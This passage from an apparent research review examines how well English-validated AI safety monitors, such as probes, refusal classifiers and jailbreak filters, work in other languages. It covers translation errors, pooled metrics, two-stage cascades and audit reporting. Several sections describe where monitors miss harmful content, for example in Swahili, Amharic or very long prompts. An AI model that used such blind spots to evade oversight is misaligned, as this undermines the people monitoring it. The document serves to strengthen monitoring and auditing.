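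Machine-translated tests also keep the topics of the English originals. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) compared machine-translated versions of MMLU, a large set of exam questions, with tests written in five Nordic and Baltic languages. It ranked 29 models on each. The rankings agreed closely for exams that overlap with MMLU's curriculum (a rank correlation of up to 0.89), but less well for questions about Swedish people and events (0.51). Once the analysis accounted for model size and language proficiency, the translated scores added no significant information about how well models knew the Swedish facts. Those questions were also the only ones without multiple-choice answers, which may explain some of the difference.

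A truth probe could show the same pattern. A good score on translated statements about chemistry or world capitals is weak evidence that the probe can detect a false claim about Swedish politics.

### When translation flips the labels

A bad translation can remove the property being tested. If "not" disappears from a false statement, the translation may be true while its label still says false. Suppose a probe is right 90% of the time and translation flips 10% of labels at random. The probe gets credit when it is right about an unflipped statement or wrong about a flipped one, so its measured accuracy is

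0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

The model caused none of this 8-point loss. In general, for a true accuracy a and a share e of flipped labels,

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = a − e(2a − 1)

The better the probe, the more it loses. A probe that guesses loses nothing.

Flipped labels affect the transfer gap less than the drop from English, because the native and English probes are tested on the same flipped labels. Suppose 10% of the Thai test labels are flipped, and the true accuracies are 90% for the native probe and 80% for the English one. The measured accuracies are then 82% and 74%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8. In general, if a fraction e of the labels is flipped, the gap is multiplied by 1 − 2e. This assumes that the native probe was trained on clean data. If its training labels are also wrong, its score may fall further, which would shrink the gap more.

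AUROC is unaffected by a language offset, but translation errors can still lower it. If translation flips the same share e of true and false statements in a balanced test, the measured AUROC is e + (1 − 2e) × the true AUROC. With 10% of labels flipped, a true value of 0.95 falls to 0.86, and a perfect probe scores only 0.90. A low AUROC can therefore result from wrong labels even if the English direction still separates true from false statements.

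Translation errors may also affect one class more than the other. Suppose translation makes a fifth of harmful requests harmless but leaves harmless ones harmless. A probe that catches 90% of harmful requests and flags 10% of harmless ones will appear to catch only 74% of the requests labelled harmful (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). Its accuracy on a balanced test is again 82%, but the whole drop from 90% comes from harmful requests it appears to miss.

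*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) examines English benchmarks that the translation service DeepL had translated into other official EU languages. In one French MMLU item, the answer "Wrong" had become "Faux" (false), which turned a moral judgement into a factual one. In a Danish item, a shorter stopping distance had become a shorter stopping time.

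GPT-5.2 found at least one error in 63% of the translated cases. Models were about 7 percentage points less likely to answer these cases correctly, after adjusting for whether they could answer the English version. That works out to a loss of about 4.3 points over the whole test. Most of the errors evidently didn't change the answer, so counting translation errors greatly overstates the share of flipped labels. The estimated loss is correlational, and GPT-5.2's error marks matched those of professional translators only moderately well. The estimate may also be too low for languages such as Yoruba, where translation systems are weaker.

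The errors hardly changed the models' ranking, so comparing two probes on the same translated text is probably safer than comparing one probe's scores in two languages.

### Replies translated back into English

Steering experiments add another translation step when the classifier that judges the replies works in English. Wang and colleagues translated each non-English request and reply into English, then used WildGuard, a safety classifier, to decide whether the model had refused.

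Suppose that after translation the classifier misses a share m of refusals and mistakes a share f of compliant replies for refusals. If the true refusal rate is r,

measured refusal rate = r(1 − m) + (1 − r)f

If a model refuses 80% of requests (r), and the classifier misses 15% of refusals (m) and counts 5% of other replies as refusals (f), the measured refusal rate is 69%. If the classifier makes fewer mistakes on English replies, a model that refuses equally often in both languages will look less safe in the other language. The errors also reduce the measured effect of steering to 1 − m − f times the true effect, so a vector that raises the true refusal rate by 50 points will appear to raise it by 40.

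Translating replies can also hide incoherence. A translation system may turn a garbled Yoruba reply into fluent English, which the classifier may then count as compliance. Google Translate may also make a harmful request harmless. A model can rightly answer such a request, but the answer still counts as compliance with a harmful one. If this happened to 10% of requests, a model that refused every harmful request and answered every harmless one would have a compliance rate of 10%, the level above which Wang and colleagues highlight a language as vulnerable.

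A judge that reads the target language doesn't need the replies translated back, but it makes its own mistakes, as GPT-4.1 did with sentiment in Javanese. Native speakers could label a few hundred replies to estimate m and f for either kind of judge. The true rate is then (measured rate − f)/(1 − m − f), which again gives 80% in the example.

### What each safeguard catches

The studies used five kinds of safeguard against bad or unnatural translation.

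| Safeguard | Used by | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating back into English | Wang and colleagues, Alvi and colleagues | Large changes of meaning | Unnatural wording, and errors that the return trip undoes |
| Review by linguists | Xiao and colleagues | Wrong meaning, bad grammar | English topics and correct but foreign-sounding phrasing |
| Native speakers' corrections | Karne, *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* | Wrong meaning, unnatural phrasing | English topics, traces of English structure |
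| Local rewriting | *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* | Foreign idioms and settings | Changes in content between versions |
| Questions written in the target language | Xiao and colleagues | Translation artifacts of every kind | Differences in topic and difficulty between languages |

Back-translation is the weakest check because it doesn't test the text that the model reads. The French "Faux" could easily come back as "wrong", which would hide the error. An error in the translation back to English can also make a good translation look bad. Wang and colleagues scored the returned English for similarity in meaning to the original, on a scale where identical texts score 100. Among the 11 languages they report, scores ranged from 72.4 for Yoruba to 91.4 for Dutch. They consider the Yoruba score adequate, but it is an average, so it doesn't show how many requests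 stopped being harmful. On their other measure, which counts shared word sequences, Yoruba scored better than Thai and Korean. Japanese and Chinese are missing from the check.

Alvi and colleagues checked 100 texts per language from each dataset. Three team members speak Bangla natively and read the Bangla texts directly, but the team checked French and Amharic only by back-translation. So Amharic, the language on which their detector did worst, got the weaker check. Even if a sample of 100 texts contains no mistakes, the true error rate could be as high as 3%.

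Karne asked two native speakers per language whether each paraphrase kept the original meaning and sounded natural. Their agreement was perfect in English, high in Russian and only moderate in Serbian. Their corrections typically changed one to three words, and the results were much the same for corrected and uncorrected sentences. Bad paraphrases are therefore unlikely to explain the features' miss rates in Serbian. But the Serbian sentences are translations, so the miss rates could be different on text originally written in Serbian.

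Xiao and colleagues built a second dataset, SeaRefuse, largely from questions in each target language. They made questions unanswerable by replacing a real name with an invented one, and linguists checked the test questions. Probes were right 93 to 97% of the time in all five languages, compared with about 87% on the translated false-premise questions. Spotting an invented name is a different task from spotting a false premise, so the gap doesn't show that translation lowered the score.

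In part of the SeaRefuse test set, GPT-4o wrote the unanswerable questions, while the answerable ones came from existing question sets. A probe could therefore score well by detecting GPT-4o's style, although the training questions with swapped names make this harder to learn. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) looks for signs of translation in text that models write directly in other languages. If such text resembles translated English, having a model write test questions directly in a language won't avoid the effects of translation.

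### A three-way test

To isolate the effect of translation, a researcher would run the same English probe on native text, human translations and machine translations, matched by topic. For a truth probe in Thai, Thai speakers would write true and false statements on a fixed list of topics. English speakers would write statements on the same topics, and a professional translator and a translation system would each translate them into Thai. A native probe, trained on separate statements written in Thai, would be run on each version for comparison. The results might look like these invented ones.

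| Thai test statements | English probe's accuracy | Native probe's accuracy | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written in Thai | 76% | 88% | 12 points |
| Translated by a person | 82% | 87% | 5 points |
| Translated by machine | 76% | 80% | 4 points |

Here the English probe scores the same on native text and machine translations only because two errors cancel out. English-like wording in the translations raises the probe's score by 6 points, and flipped labels lower it by the same amount. Testing the native probe as well exposes the distortion, since the transfer gap on the machine-translated text is only a third of its true size.

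Thai speakers should also relabel every statement without seeing the original label. If scores on the machine translations then rise to match those on the human translations, wrong labels caused the difference; otherwise, the wording is a more likely cause.

Matching by topic doesn't guarantee equal difficulty, because Thai writers may produce subtler falsehoods than English writers do. One remedy is to translate the Thai-written statements into English and back to get native and translated versions of the same content. The test also needs to be fairly large. With 1,000 statements per version and accuracy near 85%, the difference in accuracy between two independent versions has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so an effect of one or two points would be hard to detect.

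None of the studies discussed here runs this test on a model's activations. Artetxe and colleagues came closest with their Spanish examples and two English translations of them, but they measured the answers of trained classifiers and had no examples on the same topics originally written in English. They released the Spanish dataset, so a researcher could compare an English entailment probe's scores on its original Spanish and on XNLI's translated Spanish. The topics of the two datasets would differ, but this would be an easy first check.

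## What an English-only audit of model internals can assure

An auditor who tests an internal monitor only on English text learns how well it works in English. But the decision to release a model usually covers everyone who will use it, including people who write in Swahili or Thai. A good English result can make the auditor more confident that the monitor works for those users than the evidence supports.

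### The argument for false assurance

The argument has five premises:

1. The developer or auditor validated the tool only in English.
2. The model serves people who use other languages.
3. The tool can perform worse in those languages.
4. Validation in English can't reveal the drop.
5. Decisions based on the validation apply to all users.

Researchers have validated many published probes and features only in English. It's unclear whether this is also true of monitors in commercial products, because two large developers didn't break down their main published results by language.

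People use general-purpose chat models in many languages, and *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) describes a persistent gap between these languages and the ones safety research covers. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (Alanova, Minko and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of nearly 300 safety papers, which found that even Chinese and Arabic were underrepresented by a factor of five to ten.

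Studies have established the drop in performance only for particular tools, models and languages. Comparisons with native tools show a drop for hallucination detectors in Arabic (in some models), toxicity classifiers in Spanish and Russian, and grammaticality probes in a group of five languages. The evidence on probes for harmful requests in Telugu, Swahili and Amharic is weaker because it includes no comparison with native probes.

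Validating a monitor in English can't reveal a drop in its performance on Thai, because English texts contain no information about the language offset that shifts Thai scores. Two monitors with identical English results can therefore perform very differently in Thai. Karne found that feature labels don't show which languages a feature misses.

A similar failure occurred during the development of a commercial monitor, though the cause was prompt length. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. One probe trained on short prompts missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of attacks placed in very long prompts. Testing it only on short prompts would have made it look adequate. Other changes are harmless, but someone has to measure them to find out which. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026)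 trained probes at one batch size and numerical precision and ran them at another, and accuracy on prompts never moved by more than 0.47 percentage points in 1,392 comparisons.

The last premise describes normal practice. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, developers now use probes to monitor for misuse in production, and they train them once per model, task and precision. One probe then covers all the traffic.

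A pre-release audit that uses only English prompts has a further gap, because the model may behave differently in other languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) put 75 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in six languages. The model gave no unsafe responses in English, but gave 35 out of 375 (9.3%) across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. From the English result alone, an auditor could have concluded with 95% confidence that the rate of unsafe responses was below about 4%. Some of the difference may come from the machine translation or from the small classifier that judged the responses.

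An English-only audit can establish that a model has a fault. If a probe leads an auditor to a confirmed case of deception in English, the model can deceive, and that may justify withholding it from users of every language. But an audit that finds no faults in English can't establish that the model is safe for people who use it in other languages.

### How a pooled figure hides a weak language

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of harmful cases in English and 60% in Swahili, and that Swahili accounts for a tenth of the cases (the numbers are invented). Out of 1,000 harmful cases, it catches 810 of 900 in English and 60 of 100 in Swahili. The pooled figure is

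0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 60% = 87%

The monitor misses Swahili cases four times as often as English ones, and Swahili accounts for 40 of the 130 misses. But a reader would probably accept the pooled figure of 87% as close to the 90% from the English test. Even if the monitor caught no Swahili cases, the pooled figure would still be 81%.

The pooled figure also depends on the mix of languages. If the model became popular in East Africa and Swahili's share of harmful cases rose to 30%, the same monitor would catch 81% overall.

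Kramár and colleagues, for example, pool the errors on nine test sets into one score, which gives false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as much weight as missed attacks. The probe that missed 88% of attacks in very long prompts had a combined error of 3.5%, compared with 2.6% for the probe they selected, which missed 3% of these attacks. The failure is obvious only because they also published the error on each test set.

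An audit that reports a separate catch rate for each language needs many more test cases from small languages than their share of the traffic would supply. If the test set matched the traffic, a language with 1% of the cases would contribute ten to a test of 1,000 harmful cases. If the monitor caught six of them, the 95% interval for its catch rate would run from about 31% to 83%. Estimating a catch rate near 60% to within five points takes about 370 harmful cases, whatever the language's share of the traffic.

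### Languages in which losses are small

Wiryadi found that AUROC dropped by about one percent in Indonesian, which makes a collapse there unlikely for similar probes and suggests that losses may be small in languages with plenty of training text. But AUROC doesn't measure how a monitor performs at the threshold set in English. It's also hard to predict which languages are safe. Arabic has far more text than Amharic or Hausa, yet hallucination detectors transferred well to it in some models and badly in others.

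English directions often work in other languages, so it is fair for an auditor to start by assuming that a new one will work in any given language. This assumption becomes weaker as the number of languages grows. If a direction has a 95% chance of transferring well to each language, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of transferring well to all of 20 languages is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. At 80% per language, it is about 1%. In practice the outcomes are probably correlated, which makes complete success more likely, but the auditor still wouldn't know in which languages the direction failed.

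### Translating inputs before monitoring

A developer could instead translate every input into English and monitor the translation. Alanova and colleagues cite a study of toxic text in which this worked better than multilingual classifiers, especially for low-resource languages. They also warn that translation can change the meaning of a jailbreak. In Gallifant and colleagues' toxicity tests, translating first was no better than training a classifier in the original language, but many languages lack the labelled data to train one.

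Whether translation helps depends on how often it removes the sign of harm. If this happens to a share q of harmful requests, and the monitor flags a share f of harmless English text, then

share caught = (1 − q) × share caught in English + q × f

If q is 10%, f is 1% and the monitor catches 90% in English, it catches about 81% in Swahili with translation, compared with 60% without. Translation is better until q reaches about a third. The objection is therefore strong for monitors of harmful requests, though the developer needs Swahili test data to estimate q.

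Translating text into English suits a probe less well than a separate classifier, because the developer has to run the model again on the translation, which loses most of the probe's savings in computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) estimates that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate 4-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

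For some properties, translation also changes what the probe measures. A harmful request is still harmful in a good translation, but whether the model believes its own answer, or will solve a problem, depends on how it processes the language it is given. Qwen3-4B solves far more maths problems in English than in Swahili, so a probe reading taken on the English translation could be accurate for English and wrong for the answer the Swahili user receives.

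### Monitors of outputs as a second check

A monitor that reads the model's replies as text might catch what a probe misses. Cunningham and colleagues found some support for this in exchanges from people hired to attack the system. A probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other, so combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues don't report this correlation by language, and both monitors may be weak in the same languages if their training data are mostly English.

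There is evidence that text-based monitors also perform worse outside English. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* cites work in which English-centric classifiers did much worse on prompts fully localised to African languages. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* cites similar findings for monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

How much a second monitor helps also depends on how the developer connects it to the first. Suppose that in Swahili a probe catches 60% of harmful cases, a text monitor catches 80%, and their errors are independent. If both check every exchange, together they miss 0.4 × 0.2, or 8%, of harmful cases. If the text monitor sees only what the probe passes on, together they catch 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%, which is less than either would catch alone. Developers use the second arrangement to save money, usually with a low threshold for the probe so that it passes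 on most harmful cases. An audit would need to test whether that threshold is also low enough in Swahili.

Language isn't always the main difficulty. Alanova and colleagues' own filter compares each input with 13,811 known English jailbreak prompts, using a threshold set to flag at most 1% of safe prompts. On one set of standard attacks, it caught 92% in English and 79 to 88% in Russian, Chinese and Arabic. On the most varied set of unsafe prompts, it caught no more than 7% in any language, including English, so it adds little as a second check on prompts like these.

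### What developers have published

Kramár and colleagues work at Google DeepMind, and their findings informed probes that now run in Gemini. They tested probes on long prompts, conversations with several turns, jailbreaks and harmless questions that resemble attacks, but none of the nine test sets represents a change of language. Some of the harmless data came from real traffic, which may include other languages, so the false-alarm rates may partly cover them. The main results don't separate the attacks by language. The paper concludes that probes need diverse training data to generalise broadly, and the same may apply to languages.

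Cunningham and colleagues describe a system for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which a linear probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In a December 2025 trial on real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. In about 1,700 hours of attempts to defeat the system, people found one serious vulnerability. These figures are also pooled.

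The flag rate counts exchanges that the system would have blocked, so it does not directly measure the harmful ones that the system missed. But comparing the share of exchanges that the probe passes on in each language would provide a warning sign without needing labels. If Thai were typical, a developer would expect the probe to pass on about 550 of 10,000 Thai exchanges. A count of 50 would suggest that the Thai scores are shifted, or that Thai users ask about different things.

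Neither paper's main results include a multilingual validation of the internal monitor. Google DeepMind and Anthropic may have run such tests without publishing them.

Multilingual tests of outputs are easier to find than multilingual tests of internals. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports a joint exercise that tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Another language model judged the replies, and human annotators then checked its judgments. A good result in such a test is evidence that the model's replies are acceptable in that language, but it doesn't show that a probe would detect unacceptable ones. The human check is still a useful precedent, because auditors could check a probe's judgments the same way.

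### The EU code of practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code a voluntary tool and suggests that its safety and security chapter may shape expectations elsewhere. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can show compliance in other ways, and enforcement starts on 2 August 2026.

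The July 2025 text of that chapter doesn't mention multilingual testing or users' languages, but several of its general requirements could still cover them. Evaluations must have "external validity", meaning their results can be used as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. Developers can show this by documenting how diverse the test is and how it differs from real use. The more their case for release depends on a safety measure, the more thoroughly they must test it. They must also describe the limitations of their safety measures in a report to the Commission's AI Office.

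On a natural reading of the code, a developer should test a probe in Thai, or list the lack of a test as a limitation, if it relies on the probe to keep a serious risk acceptable and expects people to use the model in Thai. But the code leaves the breadth of testing to the developer's judgment, and a developer could argue that English tests are enough. The developer has to publish only a summary of the report, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office could therefore receive results by language that the public does not see.

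### What an adequate report would contain

An adequate audit report would list every language tested and give the number of harmful and harmless cases in each. It would also compare the English-trained tool with one trained in the language being tested, using the same texts.

The report also needs the share of harmful cases caught and the share of harmless ones flagged in each language, at the threshold actually used. Alanova and colleagues' results show why both are necessary. In one test, apparently at a single threshold, their filter caught 98% of unsafe prompts in English and 70% in Arabic, but it also flagged 80% of safe prompts in English and 29% in Arabic. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the filter would catch only about 75% of unsafe English prompts at the Arabic false-alarm rate, so most of the 28-point difference comes from where the threshold falls among each language's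 scores.

For each test set, the report would say whether native speakers wrote the texts or someone translated them, and how the auditor checked them. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) sets a good example for translated data by combining automatic quality scores, checks by native speakers and a second round of judging on back-translated text. The quality scores differed little between its six languages, so bad translation is unlikely to explain the differences it found.

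Finally, a scope statement would name the languages in which the results support using the tool. The table, again with invented numbers, shows how to derive that statement from these entries.

| Language | Harmful cases caught | Harmless cases flagged | AUROC | Native tool's AUROC | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 1% | 0.99 | Same tool | Validated |
| Indonesian | 87% | 1% | 0.99 | 0.99 | Validated |
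| Swahili | 60% | 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.99 | Needs its own threshold and a new test |
| Amharic | 60% | 6% | 0.90 | 0.98 | Not validated, needs retraining |
| Thai | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not validated |

The monitor catches 60% of harmful cases in both Swahili and Amharic, but only the Swahili result is easy to fix. Assuming the same normal distributions of scores, a threshold set to flag 1% of harmless cases in each language would catch about 84% of harmful cases in Swahili and 30% in Amharic.

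The scope statement should also say what happens to traffic in unvalidated languages. A developer with a two-stage system could send all of it to the larger classifier, if that classifier works in those languages. If this traffic made up 5% of the total, and the probe passed 5.5% of the rest to the larger classifier, the larger classifier would check about 10% of all exchanges.
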